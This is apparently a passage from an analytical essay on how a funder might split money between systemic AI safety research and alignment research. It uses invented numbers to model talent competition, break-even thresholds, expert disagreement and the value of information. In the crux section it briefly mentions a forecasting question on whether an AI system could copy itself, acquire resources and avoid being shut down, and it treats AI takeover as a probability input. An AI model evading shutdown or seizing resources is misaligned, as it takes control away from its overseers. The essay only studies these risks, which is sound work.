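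A dangerous capability could do as much harm as a general speed-up in AI, and far more easily, because it would only have to raise the chance of a catastrophic attack from 3 per cent to 3.05 per cent. Funders of systemic research should therefore worry more about who could misuse a particular tool than about speeding up AI as a whole.

She can also choose branches with smaller side effects than the field's average. Suppose forecasting provides a quarter of the good that systemic research does but causes all of the 0.0005 side effect. If she drops forecasting and funds only the other two branches, the best systemic share rises from 22 to 24 per cent, and each dollar does more good. She could do better still by keeping the safest forecasting projects, such as work on calibration, and not funding general planning tools.

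## Whether systemic and alignment research draw on the same people

Even when systemic research creates nothing dangerous, it can set alignment research back by hiring people who would have worked on alignment. Suppose a foundation funds a team to train models that patch power plants' software, and the team hires a researcher who was about to join an alignment group. The power plants get her patches, but the alignment group loses what she would have discovered. If the team instead hires someone who would have guarded a bank's network, alignment research loses nothing. The value of a systemic grant therefore depends on talent substitutability, the degree to which people hired for one kind of research would otherwise have done the other.

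### The break-even point

In the invented split of 80 and 20, the next unit of money does 1.67 times as much good in systemic research as in alignment research. Count the good done by a unit of alignment money as 1, and let s be the share of a systemic grant's hires who would otherwise have done alignment research. If a unit of money hires equally many people in both fields, the systemic grant adds 1.67 and costs alignment s. It is the better grant as long as:

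1.67 − s > 1

A small funder should therefore switch to funding alignment research if more than 67 per cent of the people she would hire for systemic research would otherwise have worked on alignment.

This assumes that alignment grants draw nobody from systemic research. If a share t of their hires comes from there, each alignment grant costs systemic research 1.67t, and the condition becomes:

1.67 − s > 1 − 1.67t

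The table changes one assumption at a time. All the inputs are invented.

| Changed assumption | Systemic grant is worse once s exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Alignment grants draw 10% of their hires from systemic research | 84% |
| Alignment grants draw 20% of their hires from systemic research | Never |
| Money hires 1.5 times as many people in systemic research | 45% |
| Those who leave alignment are twice as productive as its average hire | 34% |
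| Alignment groups refill half the posts with equally good newcomers | Never |
| The starting split is 75 and 25 | 25% |

"Never" means the systemic grant is better even if every hire comes from alignment. The result depends heavily on the starting split, because at 75 and 25 systemic research has only a small advantage to lose.

If a funder controls the whole budget and nobody refills the posts that alignment researchers leave, spending S on systemic research leaves alignment with A − sS worth of work. The best systemic share is then the original 29.5 per cent divided by 1 + s, which is about 20 per cent if half the hires come from alignment and 15 per cent if all of them do. If the 20 units already spent on systemic research emptied alignment posts at the same rate, the small funder's threshold also falls, from 67 to 47 per cent, because the next alignment researcher is worth more.

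### Security engineers and machine-learning researchers

Alignment groups mostly want people who can design training experiments, read a model's internals or prove theorems about learning. A security engineer knows networks, access rights and how attackers get around them. A game theorist studies incentives, and a forecaster estimates probabilities from scattered evidence. Outside AI safety, security engineers can work for banks or governments, game theorists for universities and forecasters for hedge funds, so most of them were probably never going to do alignment research.

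Job advertisements offer some evidence about the first two groups. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counts the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The last column below shows how many postings would need both skills if the two were unrelated.

| Employer | Security | Research | Both | Both, if unrelated |
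|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7% | 43% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| AI companies | 48.7% | 37.1% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Universities | 19.7% | 85.6% | 14% | 16.9% |

At AI companies, the two skills appear together less than half as often as they would by chance. Only about one in six of the companies' security jobs also lists research skills. The job board lists only the most important skills for each job, which makes overlaps look rarer than they are. It also has no label for forecasting or game theory.

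Most of those security jobs, though, are ordinary engineering rather than systemic safety research. A researcher who trains a model to find software flaws could later train one to report its own mistakes, and alignment groups would gladly hire them. In universities, which do more of this kind of work, 71 per cent of the security postings also list research skills. So the more strictly a funder applies the 2021 definition, the more its grantees compete with alignment groups for staff.

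The main training programmes recruit for both fields. MATS began as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now trains people for work on "AI alignment, transparency and security". More than 200 people have been through the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025, and its mentors cover security as well as several kinds of alignment research. Anthropic has advertised for security fellows who can speed up the defensive use of AI. If the number of mentors is fixed, a security fellow who would never have considered alignment can still take a place from an alignment fellow.

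Other programmes bring in people from outside. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month programme in which experienced cybersecurity professionals work in small teams on securing advanced AI. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists another, M3, which pays senior security professionals. But the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found that very few programmes train people for AI security, while research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year.

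### What a hire costs

The 67 per cent threshold holds only if a researcher costs the same in either field. According to Larkin, MATS fellows receive $1,250 a week, and the programme adds $2,000 a week of computing. A game theorist on the same stipend who needed no computing would cost less than 40 per cent as much. At that cost, the same money would hire 2.6 times as many people in systemic research as in alignment, and the threshold would fall to 26 per cent. This is an extreme case, because most projects that count as systemic research also have to train or run models.

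Senior pay is harder to compare. MATS offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to residents who pursue their own research for up to two years. The listing *Cyber Security Entrepreneur in Residence* shows a senior penetration tester's job in Virginia at $102,000 to $179,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same money would hire about 1.6 times as many security people as MATS residents, and the threshold would be 43 per cent. But one job in Virginia is weak evidence of what a systemic project would have to pay, and anyone good enough to protect an AI company from a foreign government probably costs much more.

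Pay may also matter less than usual to people who care about AI risk. In a 2024 survey, 30 per cent of the former MATS participants who responded said they would have joined without any stipend. Such people might not leave alignment for a better-paid systemic job, though they might leave for one they thought more useful.

### The case that one small pool is being divided

Some of the people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe could do either systemic or alignment research, and every new programme competes for their time. On this view, a funder who starts a cooperation institute mostly hires researchers who would otherwise have done other AI safety work.

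The best evidence about what newcomers would otherwise do comes from the 63 scholars whom MATS trained in the winter of 2023–24. Of these, 24 per cent said that without the programme they would have done alignment research on their own, and 13 per cent said they would have done it with a mentor. Another 21 per cent would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 per cent would have taken classes. So at most 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research anyway. A systemic programme that recruited from the same applicants might therefore stay well below the 67 per cent threshold.

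However, what someone would have done for a few months is weak evidence of what they would have done over a career. A scholar who would have taken classes that winter might have joined an alignment group the following year. The 37 per cent also weakens the case for alignment grants, because it means they partly pay for work that would have happened without them. If 37 per cent of the hires in each field would have done the same kind of work anyway, the threshold falls from 67 to 42 per cent, unless the funder's estimates of what each field achieves already allow for this.

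People who have joined alignment seem to stay. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78 per cent of 72 former participants were working on alignment and 1.4 per cent on AI capabilities. Only 46 per cent of those eligible replied, and people who had left the field had less reason to answer. Even if none of the people who didn't reply still worked on alignment, 36 per cent of those eligible would.

The shortage is clearest among senior people. In late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders told John Teichman of MATS in interviews that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations often can't grow even when they have the money. In the earlier MATS survey, 95 per cent of mentors said that taking one more scholar would slow their own projects. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found that 46 per cent of 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations in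 June had an explicitly senior title, while only 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, and many senior jobs are never advertised.

This matters for the break-even calculation because counting heads can badly understate the loss. Suppose a systemic project employs one senior researcher and five juniors, and only the senior researcher would otherwise have worked on alignment. By headcount, s is 17 per cent. But if she would have supervised five alignment juniors who can't find another supervisor, alignment loses the work of six people and s is in effect 100 per cent.

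Junior positions are much easier to refill. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers. If an accepted applicant chooses a systemic project instead, the next person on the list may be nearly as good. Alignment research loses only the difference between the two, and I doubt it is large for most junior positions, because it is hard to predict which beginners will do well.

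The two fields may also compete for people who don't do research. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that leaders of AI safety organisations found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know AI. Even a new cyberdefense institute staffed by former bank employees could take the chief of staff that an alignment institute needed. The shortage of grantmakers adds to the competition, and MATS now also trains fellows for Coefficient Giving's technical safety team.

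### The case that broad problems enlarge the field

Hendrycks made the opposite argument when the four-part scheme appeared in 2021. He thought safety needed thousands of researchers, far more than the small community already worried about extinction could supply. Most academics and many industry researchers wouldn't work on problems that concerned only artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). So he wanted to offer them interesting problems that also mattered for existing systems, and to reward safety work with prestige, instead of trying to persuade them with philosophy.

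He expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and companies more willing to adopt them. He also thought reliable systems would need many small improvements, which a larger community would produce but a handful of specialists couldn't. If he is right, most people hired with a systemic grant are new to safety, and s is close to zero.

His argument supports work on broad problems but doesn't favour systemic research in particular. His example of work that helps with both present and future dangers comes from robustness research. A funder who wants to bring machine-learning researchers into safety could fund robustness research instead.

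Academics have also become much more willing to work on alignment under its own name. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the Alignment Project's first grantees. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, will study how rules and incentives can shape the behaviour of AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* also names Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, as grantees.

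These grants weaken Hendrycks's case for using a separate systemic field to bring in outsiders, since alignment money attracted them directly. The grants also make it more likely that alignment funding draws on people who could have done cooperation research. Bergemann and Morris study how to design rules under which self-interested agents behave well, which is close to what a project on bargaining between AI agents would need. If a fifth of alignment's new hires would otherwise have done systemic research, systemic grants are the better choice in the running example, however many people they take from alignment. A fifth seems high for the field as a whole, because there are few cooperation researchers for alignment to recruit.

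### What the application numbers can show

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects. The success rate of about 7 per cent was much the same as for the British systemic grants. Many people would like money for such research, but the number of applications doesn't show how many could do it well.

The 800 proposals may have come from fewer than 800 teams. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allowed one applicant to submit several distinct proposals and set no limit on how many could come from one university. Alignment grants could also be five times as large as systemic ones, which gave researchers a reason to apply even if their main interests lay elsewhere.

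The shortlists are more informative because reviewers had already removed the weakest proposals. Of the 101 shortlisted alignment proposals, 41 got no money. More than 150 outside reviewers helped choose the systemic shortlist of 82, according to the AI Security Institute, and 62 of those got no money. If even a third of these 103 unfunded proposals were good, more money could have supported capable people in both fields. But the reviewers used different criteria, so the larger number of unfunded systemic proposals doesn't show that systemic research had more good projects left to fund.

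Grants like these may not bring anyone new into either field. At a question session, one Alignment Project applicant objected that projects had to start within two weeks of the decision, which left no time to recruit. The grants also couldn't pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Such a grant mostly pays for the time of people who already have jobs, and they give up other work to do the project. A professor of telecommunications would probably give up other telecommunications research, but a professor who already works on the safety of AI agents could be giving up alignment research.

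### Whether newcomers later move to alignment

If systemic research brings new people into the field, some may eventually move to alignment and make up for the people alignment lost to systemic work. The AI Security Institute has encouraged such moves by inviting unsuccessful applicants for systemic grants to apply to the Alignment Project. It hasn't published how many did, or how many of them won a grant.

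Suppose that a systemic programme diverts 70 per cent of its hires from alignment research, slightly above the break-even threshold. The other 30 per cent are newcomers, some of whom move to alignment after three years. If the mean wait for transformative AI is 4 years, that delay roughly halves the value of their alignment work. About a fifth of the newcomers would have to move for the programme to break even, assuming that each then does as much alignment work as a diverted researcher would have done. If the programme diverted 80 per cent of its hires, it would fall short even if every newcomer moved.

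People can also move the other way. Lisa Thiergart was a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, and founded its technical governance team. She later started the SL5 Task Force, which plans data centres that could withstand attacks by a state. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* says the work brought together more than 100 security specialists from AI companies, American intelligence agencies and elsewhere.

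By headcount this is an excellent trade, because one person left an alignment organisation and more than 100 specialists contributed to a problem that few of them would have tackled together. Many of them already worked on AI security, so not all were new to the field. But the case suggests that a systemic project can be worth a senior safety researcher's time if her main job is to organise experts whom alignment groups would never have hired.

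### When AI agents do the routine work

AI agents could remove much of this competition. If agents write the code and run the experiments, a cyberdefense project doesn't need to hire the junior researcher whom an alignment group also wants. It needs computing power instead, which a small funder can buy without taking any from alignment. More than 60 per cent of what MATS spends on a fellow's stipend and computing already goes to computing, and the agents that Chen and colleagues tested cost a few dollars an hour.

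Someone still has to decide what the agents should do and check the results. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice when a program is badly designed, whereas beginners often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expect less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and more for people with good judgement about research. Automation could therefore worsen the shortage of senior people while easing the shortage of everyone else.

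How much systemic and alignment research compete depends on whether the same people can supervise both. A security expert can test a patch by repeating the original attack, but may not be able to tell whether an experiment on deception supports its conclusion. An alignment researcher may not notice that a patch will shut down a pump. But *Applications Open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* argues that as code gets easier to produce, the difficult part becomes specifying what a program should do and checking that it does it. People who are good at that would be useful in alignment too.

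A funder can find out some of this before making a grant by asking who will check the agents' work and what that person would do without the money. A team led by a former grid engineer could run thousands of agents with almost no loss to alignment research. But if the supervisor is one of the few people who can judge alignment research, the field could lose a great deal, even if the team has no other human staff.

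## Which disagreements change the split most

In the running example, systemic research should get 29.5 per cent of the budget. The table shows how much that share changes when a funder who controls the whole budget varies one input and keeps the rest fixed. The inputs are still invented, and the ranges reflect the disagreements about each one.

| Input | Range | Lowest share | Highest share | Difference in points |
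|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of takeover | 1% to 50% | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Share of takeover risk that alignment removes | 1% to 10% | 18% | 57% | 39 |
| Systemic research's time to use | 2 to 8 years | 13% | 41% | 28 |
| Shares of takeover and attack risk that systemic research removes | None, up to 3% and 5% | 14% | 39% | 25 |
| Mean wait for transformative AI | 1.4 to 34 years | 15% | 39% | 24 |
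| Risk added as a side effect | 0.1 points by systemic research, or 0.05 by alignment | 12% | 33% | 21 |
| How fast returns diminish, starting from 80 and 20 | Logarithmic to η = 0.375 | 29.5% | 50% | 20 |
| Probability of gradual failure | 0% to 20% | 22% | 41% | 19 |
| Systemic hires who leave alignment | All to none | 15% | 29.5% | 15 |

A small funder facing the hypothetical 80/20 split only has to choose which field to fund. Within these ranges, the probability of gradual failure and the shape of the returns never change her choice. Any of the other seven inputs can, so those seven are possible cruxes for her.

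The order of the rows depends on the ranges as much as on the formula. The probability of takeover comes first largely because its range runs from 1 to 50 per cent. For a funder who is sure that it lies between 5 and 20 per cent, systemic research's share would range from 22 to 39 per cent, and takeover would drop to eighth place. Ranking the inputs by the effect of doubling each one gives a different order. Doubling systemic research's time to use lowers its share by 16 points, compared with 8 points for doubling the probability of takeover.

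The wide range for takeover reflects a real dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, found that the experts' median scores for expected harm were fairly close together, but that they disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Still, a funder looking for her own cruxes should use the range she finds believable, which may be much narrower than that of published opinion.

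### Changing several inputs together

People rarely differ on just one input. The next table follows two imaginary funders, one expecting fast change and the other slow change, and adds their beliefs to the running example one at a time.

| | Fast change | Systemic share | Slow change | Systemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | | 29.5% | | 29.5% |
| Change the mean wait | 2 years | 20% | 20 years | 38% |
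| Also change the probability of takeover | 30% | 12% | 1% | 68% |
| Also change a third input | Systemic research takes 8 years | 2% | Gradual failure has a 20% chance | 71% |

No single change in the first table takes systemic research's share below 12 per cent, but three together reduce it to 2 per cent. With a mean wait of 2 years, research that takes 8 years has less than a 2 per cent chance of being finished in time. For the funder who expects slow change, the last step adds only 3 percentage points because her earlier steps have already moved most of the money. The same change adds 12 points on its own.

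Beliefs like these tend to go together partly because one cause affects several inputs. If AI improves quickly, researchers have less time to align it and governments have less time to respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The survey closed in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach, so the answers don't reflect it.

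Someone can hold one belief in a bundle without holding the others. For example, they can expect transformative AI very soon and also think it will be easy to control. With a mean wait of 2 years for transformative AI and a 1 per cent chance of takeover, systemic research's share of the funding is 47 per cent.

Suppose a third funder thinks the two funders in the table are equally likely to be right. She could combine their views in three ways:

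- averaging their inputs and then using the formula gives 34 per cent;
- averaging their two answers gives 36.5 per cent;
- averaging the weights that each of them gives to each field, and then dividing, gives 43 per cent.

The first method produces an intermediate scenario that neither funder believes in, with a mean wait of 11 years and a 15.5 per cent chance of takeover. Similarly, a funder who takes the median answer to each survey question separately may end up with a set of beliefs that no respondent holds.

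Averaging the two funders' answers is a compromise that gives each funder equal say. If the third funder wants to lower the chance of catastrophe as much as possible, she should average the weights instead. Research does about one and a half times as much good in the slow world as in the fast one, so the slow world should count for more.

### An attempt to find the cruxes

The most thorough attempt to measure cruxes about AI risk is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers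 and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
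| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explained little of even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the policy response to AI, as governments had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think catastrophe was. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage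 points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent therefore can't see more than a 10 per cent chance that she will one day raise it to 1 per cent or more. The questions also covered only the first seven years of a period that runs to 2100, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened at once, so we can't tell from the study how much a whole set of cruxes would explain.

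The groups also had different cruxes. Concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment and alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Broader assumptions lay behind these cruxes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that concerned participants rely on long chains of argument because predicting a break with history requires them.

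One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants may have reasoned that colleagues they respect would only do so because of new evidence. But the result also suggests that people may partly adopt their sets of beliefs from those around them. If so, ten advisers from one circle provide much less information than ten independent ones.

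Nobody asked the participants to divide a budget, and the gap between their beliefs can be a poor guide to how differently they would award grants. Suppose a funder treats the final medians as probabilities of takeover and keeps the other invented inputs. The systemic share is then 68 per cent with the sceptics' median and 22 per cent with the concerned group's. If a sceptical funder raises her probability by one percentage point, her systemic share falls to 58 per cent, but if a concerned funder lowers hers by one point, her systemic share rises by only about half a point. Evidence that hardly narrows the gap in beliefs can therefore change a sceptic's grants substantially.

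### Later work on measuring cruxes

In a companion study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. It then ranked the questions by value of information, which for a forecast means how much uncertainty an answer is expected to remove:

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

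Here p is the forecaster's current probability of catastrophe, and q is the chance that the crux resolves "yes". Her probability becomes p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no". The function H(x) = −x log₂(x) − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits and is highest when x is 50 per cent.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose estimate is 25 per cent and who sees a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring result. That result would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7 per cent. Her uncertainty is 0.81 bits now and would average 0.77 bits afterwards, so answering the question would remove about 5 per cent of it. In the running example, her systemic share would rise from 20 per cent to 36 per cent after the reassuring result, or fall to 19 per cent without it.

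The highest-scoring of the 75 questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding badly, got 6.3 per cent of the maximum score. The questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, but only eight superforecasters rated the questions.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term view to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked forecasts on 38 questions from an earlier contest with 169 participants. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate,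 and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

AI systems aren't yet much help in finding cruxes. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models propose a crux for each of 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market price moved when the crux was settled. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that the cruxes a model names in advance have little to do with the points on which its own repeated forecasts differ. Finding those points required comparing many complete forecasts. People may not share this weakness, but a funder could use the same method by asking several advisers to fill in every input separately, then checking which entries explain their different answers.

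### Dividing the budget by worldview

Some foundations respond to deep disagreement by setting aside money for each point of view. In 2018, Open Philanthropy described a plan to divide its capital into "buckets" that follow different worldviews, meaning broad sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* still defends this approach for large funders, though it offers no precise formula and accepts that a small donor can reasonably back one worldview.

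Its main argument is that when funders have different values, such as when one cares about animals and another only about people, there may be no neutral scale on which to compare their grants. This argument has little force here, because both funders in the example want to prevent the same catastrophes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast, found that the disputes are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals.

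The practical arguments apply better here. Spreading money avoids paying for a field's weakest projects, which the formula already accounts for, and it keeps expertise in both fields in case the evidence changes. Suppose a foundation gives half its budget to each of the two imaginary funders and each follows her own formula. Systemic research then gets 36.5 per cent rather than the 43 per cent that is best on average, but the chance of catastrophe is less than 0.01 percentage points higher. Following only the slow-change funder would raise it by about 0.12 points, and following only the fast-change funder by about 0.8, though assuming logarithmic returns probably exaggerates the harm of leaving a field with almost nothing.

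Funders with separate buckets can also work against each other. If each can see the other's choices, the one who wants systemic research to get 2 per cent will put everything into alignment, the one who wants it to get 71 per cent will put everything into systemic research, and the combined share will be 50 per cent. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues more generally that fixed buckets miss changes that funders of every worldview would welcome, unless the funders trade. For example, the slow-change funder might agree to choose systemic projects that are ready within a year if the other paid for some long-term alignment theory.

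### Choosing projects that suit several views

A funder can also look for projects that do well whichever view is right. Suppose a systemic project lowers risk as much as a typical one but comes into use after one year, instead of the four or eight years the two imaginary funders expect. The slow-change funder would value it 16 per cent more than a typical one, while the fast-change funder would value it 33 times as much.

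But quick projects often achieve less. For someone who thinks the two views are equally likely, a quick project is better if it keeps at least 58 per cent of the usual benefit. Below that, they would be giving up expected safety for the assurance that their work is useful whichever view is right.

### Paying for evidence

Information is valuable to a funder only if it might change a grant. Suppose a small funder has $10 million and thinks systemic research is equally likely to take 2 years or 8 years to be put to use. The figures below use the other invented inputs and the starting split of 80 and 20. They count the good done by a dollar of alignment research as 1.

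| Choice | If it takes 2 years | If it takes 8 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Systemic research | 2.76 | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| The better field in each case | 2.76 | 1 | 1.88 |

Without more evidence, she should fund systemic research, for an expected return of 1.69 per dollar. Learning the answer for certain would raise her expected return to 1.88, so she should be willing to spend up to about 10 per cent of her budget, or $1 million, on learning it.

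Real evidence is less reliable. She might pay for a trial with a few power companies that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the trial's result was 8 years, systemic research would still be worth 1.04 per dollar. She would still fund it, so the trial would be worth nothing to her. A trial that was right 90 per cent of the time could change her mind, and would be worth up to about $480,000.

If the mean wait for transformative AI is 4 years, it also isn't worth holding back all her money for more than about five months to get an answer, even a free and certain one. She would do better to make some grants in the meantime, or to attach the trial to a project she already wants to fund.

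She should also choose a question that research can answer. The probability of takeover affects the split most in the first table, but eight weeks of organized debate barely changed anyone's estimate of AI risk. How long power companies take to install a tool is a narrower question, and a trial can answer much of it.

### Guesses behind decimals

Critics of such models object that a result of 29.5 per cent looks like a measurement but is calculated from guesses, which a funder with a favourite field can adjust until she gets the answer she wants. A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence there is for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that an AI risk will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

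The answers can give a range rather than a single figure. If an adviser thinks the evidence supports at least a 10 per cent chance of takeover, and that the evidence against it rules out anything above 60 per cent, the formula gives a systemic share between 15 and 29.5 per cent. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting either number alone.

Defenders can reply that a funder who refuses to write down numbers still has to divide her money, and her division implies beliefs that nobody can check. If the numbers are written down, a colleague can pick one he disputes and see whether changing it would change the grant. False precision does little harm, since a funder who misses the best share by a few percentage points loses almost nothing.

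The reply is weaker if the formula is wrong. Changing each input in turn can't reveal a path to catastrophe that the table leaves out, or show that one field's success depends on the other's. Such dependence can push the best split towards half and half. A funder should try several formulas as well as several sets of numbers, and be most confident in grants that look good under several of them.
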